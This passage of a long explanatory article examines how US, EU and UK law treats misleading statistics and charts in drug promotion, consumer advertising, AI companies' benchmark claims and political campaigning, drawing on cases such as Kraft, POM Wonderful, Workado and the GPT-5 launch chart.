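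A company also may not imply that a study represents more experience with the drug than it does, or hide credible information about how much of a result may be a placebo effect. Paragraph (e)(7)(v) covers any analysis that violates "established principles of statistical theory". Because the regulation relies on the statistical profession's standards, it can keep up with new methods, although experts may disagree about what those standards require in a given trial.

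### Fair balance

An accurate chart of a drug's benefits can still break the rules if the company plays down the risks. Under the *fair balance* requirement in paragraph (e)(5)(ii), a company that describes effectiveness in more detail than the statute demands must balance it with true information on side effects and contraindications (the conditions in which patients shouldn't take the drug). A company meets the requirement if its account of the risks is "comparable in depth and detail" with its claims, which isn't judged by counting words or seconds.

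Under paragraph (e)(7)(viii), the FDA must also consider prominence, including type size, layout, contrast, headlines and white space. A misleading part of an advertisement stays misleading even if another part gives the truth, so a footnote on page four doesn't correct a misleading chart on page one. In June 2026 the FDA objected to two videos for the cancer drug Photofrin. According to Covington's summary of the letter, the serious warnings appeared as small still text for about five seconds, after large, colourful, animated claims of benefit.

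*Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), an FDA rule, requires television ads to present a drug's major risks in consumer-friendly language, in audio and on-screen text at the same time, with no distracting pictures or music while the risks are presented.

### A risk that falls from 2% to 1%

Suppose 2% of the patients in a trial's control group have a stroke, against 1% of those who take the drug.

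- relative risk reduction: (2 − 1) / 2 = 50%
- absolute risk reduction: 2% − 1% = 1 percentage point
- number needed to treat: 1 / 0.01 = 100

So if 100 people take the drug for as long as the trial lasted, one of them on average avoids a stroke. About 98 would not have had one anyway, and one has a stroke despite the treatment. As with the side effect that doubled from one patient in 10,000 to two, the relative figure hides the base rate:

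| Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | People treated per person helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 points | 10 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point | 100 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01 points | 10,000 |

A company can also mix the two formats. If the same drug raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%, the company could advertise a 50% cut in strokes next to a one-percentage-point rise in bleeding, even though the drug causes one serious bleed for every stroke it prevents.

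The one-point reduction is also subject to sampling error. With 5,000 patients in each group, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the number needed to treat could be between about 70 and 190. With 500 in each group, the interval includes zero.

Experiments show that the format of a statistic changes what people prefer. In 1993 David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients in a clinic waiting room to choose between two drugs for an imaginary disease. The drugs worked equally well, but the researchers described one drug's benefit in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms. About 57% of the patients chose the drug with the relative figure, 15% chose the other, and the rest had no preference or didn't know.

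Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of statistical formats for the Cochrane Library in 2011. People found relative risk reductions more persuasive than absolute ones, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and perceived them as larger. They understood the two formats about equally well, although the FDA believes consumers find relative figures harder to understand. The participants mostly judged hypothetical treatments, so the studies are weaker evidence about what patients do in a doctor's office. The perceived size of the benefit is probably the more important result in law, because the test is the impression an ad gives.

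### The 2023 guidance

The FDA's advice on this problem is in FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), which covers material aimed at the public. One of its examples is a television advertisement for a drug that cuts strokes from 2% to 1%. The FDA advises the company to state the two percentages right beside the 50% figure and with equal prominence. It also advises companies to:

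- give the control group's result whenever they give the treatment group's
- use one numerical format throughout, and one denominator
- avoid words such as "only" in front of the rate of a serious side effect
- make the height of each bar proportionate to its value
- show the whole group as well as the people affected, for instance with an array of 100 figures of which one is shaded

The guidance's model bar chart does not truncate the vertical axis. The FDA is much more specific here than the SEC, which says only "to scale". The two bars would not follow the FDA's advice. A company would need to start the axis at zero, which makes bars for 40% and 44% look nearly the same.

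The guidance's recommendations are not binding, and in a footnote the FDA says it does not intend to settle when a figure is truthful. A company therefore doesn't automatically break the law by advertising "50% fewer strokes" without the base rate. The FDA would have to show that the figure is misleading on its own or that the omitted base rate is a material fact.

### Letters about graphs and figures

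The FDA mostly enforces these rules by letter. It sends an untitled letter to ask a company to stop, or a more serious warning letter to threaten further action. Both set out the agency's allegations before any court has tested them.

In August 2023, the FDA sent AstraZeneca a warning letter about a sales aid that its representatives used with doctors to promote the lung drug Breztri. According to the FDA's *AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2023), the aid contained a graph of time to death from any cause and claimed a "49% observed relative difference" from another treatment. The FDA objected that the trial could not support any conclusion about deaths, but did not criticise how the company had drawn the graph. The researchers had planned to test a series of outcomes in order, and the results failed to reach significance before the mortality test. Patients also had to stop taking inhaled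 steroids abruptly before treatment began, which could have affected the comparison. A line under the graph advised caution, but the FDA considered it insufficient.

The same sales aid claimed a "significant" 20% reduction in severe flare-ups, with p = 0.02. Readers generally take any p-value under 0.05 as significant, but a trial with many outcomes needs stricter thresholds, as the 20 subgroups illustrate. This trial's threshold for flare-ups was 0.008, so the claim of significance was wrong even though every printed number was right. The FDA asked for corrective messages to the same audience and closed the case in May 2024.

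In April 2026 the FDA sent an untitled letter about a website for Amvuttra, a drug for a progressive heart disease. According to FDA (2026), the site had a prominent graphic reading "36% Lower Risk" of death over three and a half years, and another showing survival of 80% on the drug against 72% on placebo. Everyone still in the study had switched to Amvuttra after three years, so there was no placebo group by the end of that period. The FDA therefore found that the last six months of the study could not support definite claims about survival. It considered the page misleading even though the company had disclosed the switch, said that the analysis wasn't part of the original plan, and given the relative figure and both absolute rates, much as the 2023 guidance recommends. An untitled letter has no immediate legal effect, and Fierce Pharma's *Alnylam rebuked by FDA over efficacy claims on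 Amvuttra website* reported that the claims were still online two weeks later.

The FDA sent another letter that month about the website for Niktimvo, a drug for a complication of transplants. The website claimed that 75% of patients "experienced a response". Covington reports that the FDA objected because all 59 responses were partial, and said that definitions of "partial" and "complete" further down the page did not correct the misleading impression.

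The FDA also sent a letter calling efficacy claims on the website for the cancer drug Lytgobi unsupported, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities 2025 Year in Review* (2026). The site had a survival curve with labelled axes and gave a median with its confidence interval. But Lytgobi's main trial had no control group, so the curve can't show how long the same patients would have survived without the drug.

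Companies can challenge the FDA's distrust of caveats on constitutional grounds, because the United States protects commercial speech that isn't misleading. In *Amarin Pharma v. FDA* (2015), a federal court in New York stopped the agency from acting against truthful statements about an unapproved use of a heart drug. The judge approved those statements together with disclosures about the limits of the evidence. A company contesting a letter like the Amvuttra one could therefore argue that its disclosures made the figures truthful. But few companies want to go to court against the agency that approves their products, and many of the FDA's interpretations never reach a judge.

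### The campaign since September 2025

On 9 September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to enforce the drug advertising rules and increase the risk information in advertisements. The FDA announced a crackdown the same day. It sent drug companies thousands of general letters and more than 100 enforcement letters, according to RAPS's *Experts* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate "Adequate Provision" Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) counted more than 40 untitled letters in 2025 and 2026 from the office that polices prescription drug promotion, compared with five in 2024.

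*Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports a wider count by the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies. The bureau found 296 letters about promotional material up to the end of September 2026, including 212 warning letters. Of those warning letters, 98% were aimed at digital platforms and 201 concerned product websites. The bureau has an interest in making television look compliant, but the emphasis on websites matters for charts because websites have room for survival curves, unlike 60-second commercials.

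The pace has since slowed. In the second quarter of 2026, the prescription drug office posted ten untitled letters and no warning letters. Most dealt with missing risks or overstated uses, and only a few with statistics. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Gimme Shelter* concludes from the 2026 letters that the FDA, like the FTC, is judging ads by their net impression.

The campaign's main rule change concerns risk information in broadcast advertisements and has little to do with graphs. These advertisements must state a drug's major risks, but companies can leave out the longer summary of side effects and contraindications if they make "adequate provision" for viewers to find the full information, for example on a website or by telephone. The FDA wants to abolish this option and expected to publish a proposal in December 2026. *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026)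 described the rule as still in its early stages on 11 November. A public comment period would follow any proposal, so the existing rule will stay in force well into 2027 at least.

Latham & Watkins expects the change to make most television drug advertising commercially unworkable, and Zywicki argues that it would amount to a ban, deprive patients of information and violate the First Amendment. The US health department says the option is a loophole that lets companies withhold vital safety information. The dispute is not mainly about whether viewers understand the numbers, and viewers wouldn't learn from a longer list of side effects that "50% fewer strokes" means one fewer person in 100 having a stroke.

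The FDA has also asked Congress to strengthen the law. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, its April 2026 budget request proposes treating a drug as legally misbranded if a consumer advertisement creates "a misleading impression" about the drug's efficacy or approved uses. The regulation already covers much of this, but a statute would be harder to challenge in court, especially since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

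### Britain and the EU

In the United States, drug companies can show efficacy charts to the public in television and online advertisements. The consumer group Public Citizen, which petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban such advertising, notes in an article about the petition in its publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills* that New Zealand is the only other developed country to allow it as freely. EU and UK law prohibit advertising prescription medicines to the public, so their rules on graphs protect doctors and pharmacists.

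Article 92 of EU Directive 2001/83 applies to promotional documents for people who prescribe or supply medicines. The information must be accurate, up to date, verifiable and complete enough for readers to form their own opinion of the medicine's value. Companies must faithfully reproduce any tables and illustrations they take from medical journals and give the exact source. A faithful copy can still mislead if the journal's own graph has a badly cut axis, but Article 87 separately forbids any misleading advertising. In December 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed on a new directive to replace Directive 2001/83.

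The British industry's rules are more precise. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) publishes a code of practice, and the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, a self-regulatory body, rules on complaints. Under the code, graphs must give a clear, fair and balanced view, and its notes warn against "suppressed zeros" (cut axes) and unusual scales. The notes also bar companies from giving a relative risk without the absolute risk, whereas the FDA only recommends giving both. An advertisement to British doctors that promised only "50% fewer strokes" would therefore clearly breach the code.

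In a ruling published in 2024, the authority found that Pfizer had promoted an unlicensed medicine and misled readers on social media. In November 2020 a senior Pfizer employee in Britain had shared a colleague's post saying that the company's COVID-19 vaccine candidate was 95% effective. The vaccine was not yet licensed, and the post had no safety information.

The 95% was a relative figure. In the trial, 8 of roughly 18,000 people who had the vaccine caught symptomatic COVID-19, against 162 of a similar number who had a placebo, an absolute reduction of less than one percentage point. But the trial followed people for only about two months, and many more would have caught the disease over a longer epidemic. An absolute figure can understate a benefit if the reader doesn't know how long the study lasted, which is a good reason to require both figures and the length of the study.

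### Charts that AI systems draw for drug companies

Responsibility under the US rules depends on who issued the advertisement. Section 202.1(k) applies to any advertisement that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone to issue. If the advertisement breaks the rules, the company's stocks of the drug become misbranded and it is illegal to ship them. The rules also cover promotional labelling, which includes brochures and other material that companies supply about a drug, if it is distributed "by or on behalf of" one of those firms. The 2023 guidance likewise includes companies' representatives.

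As with a prospectus, a manufacturer that puts a marketing agency's AI-made graph on its website is as responsible as if a designer had drawn it, even if nobody at the company noticed that the axis was truncated. The regulation also covers media other than print. Its list has long included telephone systems, and an old answer on FDA's website, *Advertising/Labeling Definitions*, added computer programs.

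A drug company's own chatbot should be covered on the same reasoning. If a patient asks the assistant on a product's website how well the drug works and it replies with a bar chart, the company has distributed that chart. The company might object that it was only answering a question, but an assistant placed next to its advertising would have difficulty meeting the conditions in the FDA's 2011 draft guidance. There the FDA allowed firms to respond to unsolicited questions about unapproved uses, but it expected medical staff, separate from the sales team, to give truthful and balanced answers to the individual who asked.

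Fair balance is harder to apply to a chat, which has no pages. Section 202.1 requires companies to put risk information, or a prominent reference to it, on each page or pair of facing pages. If a patient asks only about benefits, the safest reading is that every answer with an efficacy figure needs the main risks beside it, because a warning three messages earlier is in "another distinct part" of the material. The numerical advice, like the fixed periods for investment returns, is easier to program because a company can make its assistant give both percentages whenever it gives a relative reduction.

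In Britain and the EU, a company might not be allowed to let a public chatbot promote a prescription medicine at all, so even a flawless chart of the drug's benefits could be unlawful advertising.

Section 202.1 does not apply to people with no connection to the drug's seller. A newspaper can print the 50% figure alone, and a general-purpose chatbot that no drug company runs or pays can give it to a patient who asks. The FDA applies the same regulations to advertisements for patients and for doctors, according to the *Prescription Drug Advertising and Promotional Labeling section of the CDER Handbook*, so a company can't relax its standards for a tool that only professionals use. The agency has some reason to be strict. It noted in *Completed Research Projects* that earlier research found that health professionals may lack the training to interpret complicated statistics, and about half of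 the data displays the agency examined in advertisements aimed at them were survival curves, line graphs or bar graphs with complex features.

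## When is a misleading figure unlawful in ordinary advertising?

General consumer law in the United States, Britain and the EU has no specific rule about charts. It forbids misleading customers by any means, and regulators and courts apply that ban to charts and percentages much as they apply it to words. A company that sells broadband or cheese therefore has no equivalent of the FDA's list of statistical faults to consult. It gets less warning of what will count as misleading, but it also can't avoid liability by following a rule on how to draw charts to the letter.

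### The FTC's test

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive commercial practices without defining them. In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC said it looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point.

A representation can be express, as when a company prints "44% of our customers are very satisfied", or implied, and a picture can imply a claim without any words. The FTC relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling confirming that the agency could examine the "visual and aural imagery" of advertisements. The court reasoned that if the agency could look only at the words, it could do little about crafty advertisers who deceived people by other means.

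The reasonable consumer test doesn't protect everyone who misreads an advertisement. In the FTC's example, an American baker can use the name "Danish pastry" even though a few people may think it all comes from Denmark. But the FTC does act if "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would probably misunderstand a claim. Its warning about accurate text under a false headline also covers fine print, because many reasonable people don't read it. The same reasoning should apply to the small numbers beside a chart's axis.

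The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, concerns a central characteristic of the product or service, or is implied and the seller intended to make it. A designer's email asking for an axis that makes the gap look bigger would therefore help the agency prove materiality, although it doesn't need to show intent to prove a violation.

The agency generally ignores obvious exaggeration and claims about taste or smell. It also hesitates to act against claims about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because sellers who depend on repeat customers have little reason to mislead them.

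Penalties under the FTC Act are often mild. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions doesn't let it recover money for consumers, so a first offender may face only an order to stop. Consumers can't sue under the Act, though many state consumer laws let them sue over similar conduct.

### When the FTC needs a survey

In the 1980s Kraft advertised that each of its processed cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk, and it linked the milk to the calcium children need. The milk claim was true, but processing removes about 30% of the calcium. The television commercials showed milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark, and the glass then became part of the label on the cheese packet. The FTC concluded that Kraft had implied that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk.

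The commissioners reached that view by watching the advertisements. Kraft argued that they should have surveyed consumers, because five lawyers can't reliably guess what the public takes from an image. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), holding that the FTC may rely on its own analysis as long as the implied claims are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". For less obvious claims, the agency needs outside evidence, preferably a survey. The judges admitted that Kraft had a good argument on policy grounds and that many commentators wanted surveys to be the rule.

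The FTC found that one set of advertisements also implied that Kraft slices had more calcium than imitation slices, partly because the ads showed a nearly empty glass beside the words about imitations. It did not find that claim in a second set, which had no such image or comparison.

When a chart exaggerates a difference by drawing one bar three times as tall as its neighbour, the message is fairly conspicuous, so the FTC could probably establish it from the ad itself, without a consumer survey. A chart showing only the years that favour the company is harder to challenge, because nothing in the image reveals the missing years. The FTC would have to argue that the company left out a material fact, and it may need evidence of what consumers expected.

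Kraft also argued that the claim was not material. In its survey, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they learned about the lost calcium. The FTC pointed to another Kraft survey, in which 71% rated calcium as very or extremely important to their decision to buy. The court sided with the FTC and said the claim exaggerated the calcium content by 30%. Measured against the true amount, the exaggeration was 43%, since 100 / 70 ≈ 1.43.

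### Evidence before the claim

*Substantiation* is the evidence an advertiser must hold before making a factual claim. A claim made without it is deceptive even if nobody can prove the claim false. For statistics, this duty often matters more than how the chart is drawn.

The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *POM Wonderful LLC v. FTC* (2015). A company that makes an *efficacy claim*, that its product works, needs a reasonable basis for it. To decide how much evidence that requires, the FTC weighs the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, how easily the company could get evidence, and what experts would expect. A company that makes an *establishment claim*, that science has shown its product works, needs evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientists. If it cites a specific kind of proof, it must have that kind of proof.

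Visual aids that suggest scientific support can turn an advertisement into an establishment claim. A chart with error bars and a journal citation could therefore raise the standard of evidence the advertiser has to meet.

POM Wonderful sold pomegranate juice and had spent more than $35 million on medical research. Its advertising used real figures from real studies.

| Subject | POM's figure | What POM left out |
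|---|---|---|
| Artery disease | 30% decrease in arterial plaque, from a study in which ten patients drank the juice | Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference |
| Blood flow to the heart | 17% improvement | Two of the trial's three measures showed no significant difference |
| Prostate cancer | Time for a tumour marker to double rose from 15 to 54 months | There was no control group, and the patients' earlier treatment often has this effect |
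| Erectile dysfunction | 47% of men reported improvement, against 32% on placebo | On the trial's only validated questionnaire there was no significant difference (p = 0.72) |

In a 2010 magazine advertisement, POM described the last result as a "50% greater likelihood of improved erections", a figure based on 47 / 32 ≈ 1.47. The advertisement called the studies "preliminary" and "initial", but the FTC decided that these words didn't change the net impression because the company otherwise described the results in wholly positive terms. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed it.

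The court upheld the finding of deception, including the FTC's view that disease claims needed randomised controlled trials. It also upheld an order requiring at least one such trial before POM again claimed that its products treat or prevent a disease. The FTC had demanded two, but the court found too little justification for a blanket two-trial rule. The First Amendment didn't protect the misleading advertisements, but it limited how much evidence the government could demand for future ones.

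### Suits by competitors

Companies can also sue each other over false advertising under section 43(a) of the federal Lanham Act. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales, so a misled customer can't bring one. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

A plaintiff who proves a claim literally false doesn't need to show how the public understood it. If the claim is true but misleading, courts usually want a survey or similar evidence. The judges in *Kraft* explained the difference by saying that courts are less well equipped than the FTC to detect deceptive advertising. The distinction matters for charts because labels with the right numbers make literal falsity harder to prove.

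But a drawing can be literally false. Jeffrey Bagnell, a Connecticut lawyer, represents people who say that Sig Sauer's P320 pistol fired without a trigger pull. He commissioned an animation of how this could happen and put it on YouTube and his firm's website. On 20 March 2026 Judge Victor Bolden permanently barred him from using it in advertising. The judge found five literally false depictions of the pistol's parts, according to *court enjoins lawyer from using exaggerated/distorted animation of misfiring gun in advertising*, by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026). For example, the animators drew a safety notch 50% shorter than the real one, and let two steel parts merge in a hidden area so that the slide could rise.

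Sig Sauer couldn't show any lost sales, but the court accepted evidence that the video had up to 37,000 views on YouTube and comments such as "Should I stop carrying my P320?" Bagnell argued that the animation was more than commercial speech because he was raising a public safety concern. Under the opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Blocks Lawyer's Distribution of Animation That Allegedly Shows "Uncommanded Discharge"* (2026), a mixed communication is commercial if it is an advertisement, refers to a specific product and has an economic motive. The animation met all three conditions.

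The injunction covers only the use of this version of the animation in advertising. Bagnell can still criticise the pistol in public and offer the same animation as evidence in court. By 26 March he had asked the judge to reconsider, according to Law360's *Sig Sauer, Inc. v. Jeffrey S. Bagnell, Esq., LLC et al*. If the ruling stands, it helps a competitor argue that a wrongly drawn bar is itself a false statement, as Hawley argued about election leaflets. The analogy isn't perfect, because the animation had no correct measurements printed beside the wrong shapes.

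A plaintiff must normally show that an advertiser's claim is false, but if the advertiser says that tests prove the claim, the plaintiff can win by showing that the tests don't support it. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), an appeals court upheld an injunction against an oil company that claimed tests had proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up. The tests showed that the oil reached the engine's parts faster, but not that it reduced wear. A bar chart of test results probably falls under the same rule even without the words "tests prove", because courts also apply the rule to implied references to tests.

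An advertisement can be literally false even if its figures are correct. On 30 March 2026 a New York court provisionally blocked T-Mobile's claim that customers could save over $1,000 a year by switching from Verizon. T-Mobile's online calculator compared its own plan at $143 a month with Verizon's at $260, a difference of $1,404 a year. As Tushnet recounts, T-Mobile had used its own promotional price but not Verizon's, and had added extras to Verizon's price that few Verizon customers buy. The court put the real saving at $228.84 a year. T-Mobile had disclosed its method, but the court held that presenting unlike plans as equivalent was false "by necessary implication", so Verizon didn't need a survey to show that consumers were misled.

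Verizon had already complained about an earlier T-Mobile savings claim to the National Advertising Division (NAD), the industry body that objected to Colgate's graph. NAD's rulings are only recommendations, so companies sometimes end up in court, but it has dealt with cut axes more directly than judges have. SGR describes a 2016 case about a line graph that Zoetis published for Simparica, its anti-parasite drug for dogs. The graph's axis gave less height to the range from 0 to 70 than to the range from 70 to 100, so each unit above 70 took up more than 70 / 30 ≈ 2.3 times as much height as a unit below 70. NAD recommended that Zoetis stop using the graph because people could reasonably read it as showing a bigger difference between the products than there was. In 2015 NAD criticised Unilever deodorant commercials whose graphs ran from 0 to 70% instead of 100%, and from 0 to 3 on a ten-point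 scale.

### The EU and the UK

EU law addresses correct but misleading figures more explicitly than the FTC Act does. Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers a practice whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's benefits, price or test results, and must be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they wouldn't otherwise have made. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that such decisions include entering a shop, so a misleading chart doesn't have to cause a sale to meet this condition. Article 7 covers material information that a trader leaves out or presents unclearly.

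The advertiser's good faith is no defence to the misleading-practice rule. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that certain hotels were available only through it. The hotels had promised it exclusivity but broke the promise. The court held that the claim could be unfair even if the agency had been careful.

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the decisions of the average consumer, who is defined as "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Although that definition suggests someone who reads axis labels, the ruling gives regulators better grounds for citing experiments such as the Yang studies of truncated axes.

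Article 12 requires that national courts or authorities be able to demand evidence substantiating a factual claim, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't produce enough. The directive protects only consumers. A separate, less detailed directive on misleading and comparative advertising protects businesses that buy from other businesses.

Britain inherited these rules and re-enacted them, with changes, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The provisions cover misleading information, deceptive overall presentation and misleading omissions. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, whereas before it had to go to court.

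Most British disputes about advertisements go first to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulatory body that can make companies withdraw advertisements but can't fine them. Rule 3.1 of its advertising code forbids misleading material, and rule 3.7 requires evidence (Taylor Wessing, 2025). One complaint is enough to start an investigation.

A company can't avoid the rules by removing the numbers from a chart. In a 2016 case, the car buyer We Buy Any Car had emailed customers a chart of how cars lose value, with two labelled axes but no figures. Some recipients complained that it suggested their cars would lose value faster and faster. According to YourMoney, the company replied that the picture had no scale and so wasn't strictly a graph. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) agreed that it technically wasn't a graph, but upheld the complaints.

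The ASA has also ruled against an accurately drawn graph. In January 2019 the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX marked bitcoin's tenth anniversary with a two-page price graph in *The Times*. It used a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the price by the same amount. CryptoGlobe (2019) reports that the ASA thought the graph was likely to mislead readers about bitcoin's value and stability. Bitcoin had fallen from about $20,000 to about $4,000 in the previous year, a loss of 80%. That drop takes up only 10% of the height of a logarithmic axis from one cent to $100,000, compared with 80% of an ordinary axis from zero to $20,000.

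Analysts often prefer logarithmic scales for long price histories because equal percentage changes look equal. The same graph might have been fine in a journal for traders, but many newspaper readers don't know how to read a logarithmic scale.

A figure can mislead when the advertiser doesn't disclose how it was calculated. British Gas advertised savings of up to £546 from switching to a heat pump. According to Gordons' *ASA ruling on greener heating and insulation products* (2026), the ASA found the claim misleading because the company hadn't disclosed that the figure came from a model. The model assumed, among other things, that customers stopped using gas entirely and had a boiler with a D efficiency rating.

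### The two bars as a satisfaction score

Suppose a broadband company surveys 1,000 of its own customers and 1,000 of a rival's, then advertises that 44% of its customers are very satisfied, compared with 40% of the rival's. The advertisement shows the two figures as bars on an axis that starts at 38%.

The printed percentages are an express claim, and the bars imply that the company's customers are much happier. Given the Yang results, the FTC could reasonably conclude that a significant minority of viewers would get that impression, and under *Kraft* it might not need a survey to do so. The company would reply that anyone can read the two percentages. It could also argue, as Kraft did, that the implied claim isn't material because customers care about satisfaction but not about the size of the lead. Kraft lost that argument over claims about calcium for children, but it is stronger when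 nobody's health is at stake.

The company would have more trouble substantiating its claim. As with the two polls, the gap is within the margin of error, so the survey doesn't establish that its customers are more satisfied. Starting the axis at zero wouldn't fix that. If the company had surveyed 10,000 customers of each company, the same gap would be outside the margin of error, and only the way the chart was drawn would be in dispute.

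A rival suing under the Lanham Act would probably have to pay for a consumer survey, because the labelled axis makes the chart misleading rather than literally false. A complaint to NAD would be cheaper, and NAD has repeatedly objected to truncated scales without requiring a survey. In the EU, the chart fits the wording of Article 6 quite well. In Britain, the company would also need to help readers check the comparison. *ASA Ruling on Comparative Claim* (2025), from the cosmetics trade association CTPA, reports that in September 2025 the ASA upheld a complaint about a company that hadn't adequately told readers where to find the supporting information.

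In each country, the company would probably redraw or withdraw the advertisement, and a large fine over this chart alone would be surprising.

### AI companies' claims about their own products

These rules also apply to the accuracy rates and test scores that AI companies often use to promote their products. Workado, an American company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as over 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model's developers had trained or tuned it to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, the model was right about 53% of the time.

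An accuracy rate depends on the material tested, and the FTC objected partly because Workado's evidence was narrower than its claim. A 98% score on student essays may support an advertisement about student essays, but not one about "all types" of text. Even then, a buyer can't tell from a single accuracy rate how often the tool wrongly labels human writing as AI-generated, which is what a teacher or editor most needs to know.

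Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and the vote was 3–0. Workado can't make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It also has to notify customers and, within a day of making a claim, describe that evidence on its website. The order doesn't require it to pay anything.

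In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December, according to the FTC's *Rytr Order*, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool whose users could generate fake reviews. The FTC approved the Workado order a month after the White House's instruction, which suggests that it still pursues companies for false claims about their own products. In 2026 it made a proposal on a separate issue, whether a chatbot's inaccurate answers can themselves be deceptive. A chatbot that a business runs for its customers also raises questions of attribution.

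A bar chart in OpenAI's August 2025 launch video for GPT-5 is a clearer example of a misleading chart. It showed scores on SWE-bench, which tests how well a model fixes real software bugs. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the bars were labelled 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for an older model called o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. But the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. The part of GPT-5's bar marked 52.8%, its score without extended reasoning, reached higher than o3's bar.

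A cut axis can't explain those bars, because a larger number gets a taller bar on any scale that runs upward. The chart made GPT-5's improvement over o3 look far larger than the actual 5.8 points. Futurism's *Off the Charts* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "mega chart screwup" and that the company corrected its blog post. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Altman blamed tired staff who had been working late.

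Under the FTC's test, the staff's tiredness is not a defence. The correction is not a complete defence either, because the FTC holds that a first contact made through deception may break the law even if the customer learns the truth later. The FTC would also normally consider a model's performance material. OpenAI could answer that the correct numbers were on the bars, and that the software developers most likely to pay for the model would read them. Given the prompt public correction, the FTC would have little reason to bring a case. A rival would struggle too, since the chart compared GPT-5 only with OpenAI's own models and the rival would have to link the chart to lost sales or a damaged reputation.

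Even with the bars redrawn, GPT-5's score of 74.9% covered only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI disclosed in small type on the chart. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71.5%. The comparison with o3 was still fair because OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for both models. If the company had advertised 74.9% against a competitor's score on all 500, it would have been comparing results from different sets of tasks, and the small type might not have been enough to correct the impression.

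## What may campaigns and pollsters do with numbers?

A political party could print the broadband company's chart from the last example on a leaflet, with the bars showing its support among voters, and almost none of the rules described so far would apply. Securities, drug and consumer law all depend on somebody selling or promoting something. A voter buys nothing, so there is no transaction for consumer law to protect and usually no lost money for a court to award.

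Legislators have other reasons to leave campaigns alone. A regulator that ruled on parties' figures would be judging the politicians who set its budget. Campaigns last a few weeks, so many rulings would come after the vote. Rival parties also have a strong motive to expose a false figure. That argument is stronger for a claim on national television than for a leaflet sent to a few thousand homes in one council ward, because rivals may hear about the leaflet too late to reply.

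### What British law covers

In Britain, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to make false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. In 2010 a special election court stripped the Labour MP Phil Woolas of his seat under this section, over leaflets that falsely linked his Liberal Democrat opponent to violent extremists.

A chart with invented figures for a candidate's expenses claims could break this rule. A chart of how often the candidate had voted for tax rises would probably be about political conduct, which the courts treat as outside the offence. Bars showing party support, like the two bars, are also outside it.

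The ASA upheld complaints about We Buy Any Car's chart with no numbers, but it couldn't consider the same chart from a political party, because the advertising industry's code exempts marketing whose main function is to influence voters. Full Fact's briefing for MPs on a 2026 elections bill traces the exemption to a decision by the code's writers after the 1997 general election. A public standards committee concluded in 1998 that the parties should adopt a code of their own, and in 2003 the Electoral Commission advised against having the ASA regulate political advertising. As a result, no independent body can rule on the accuracy of political advertising outside broadcasting. Britain bans paid political advertisements on television and radio, so the gap covers leaflets, posters and online advertisements.

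The closest thing to a rule on election charts is the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statement on the presentation of political support statistics*, which has no legal force. The regulator oversees official statistics, which don't include polls or past election results, but it received several complaints about leaflet charts during the 2024 general election. It advised campaigners to give the source and date of their figures and to draw bars in proportion to votes or poll shares, generally with an axis that starts at zero. The statement's "bad" example shows parties at 50%, 30% and 20%, with the 20% bar drawn as if it were about 5%.

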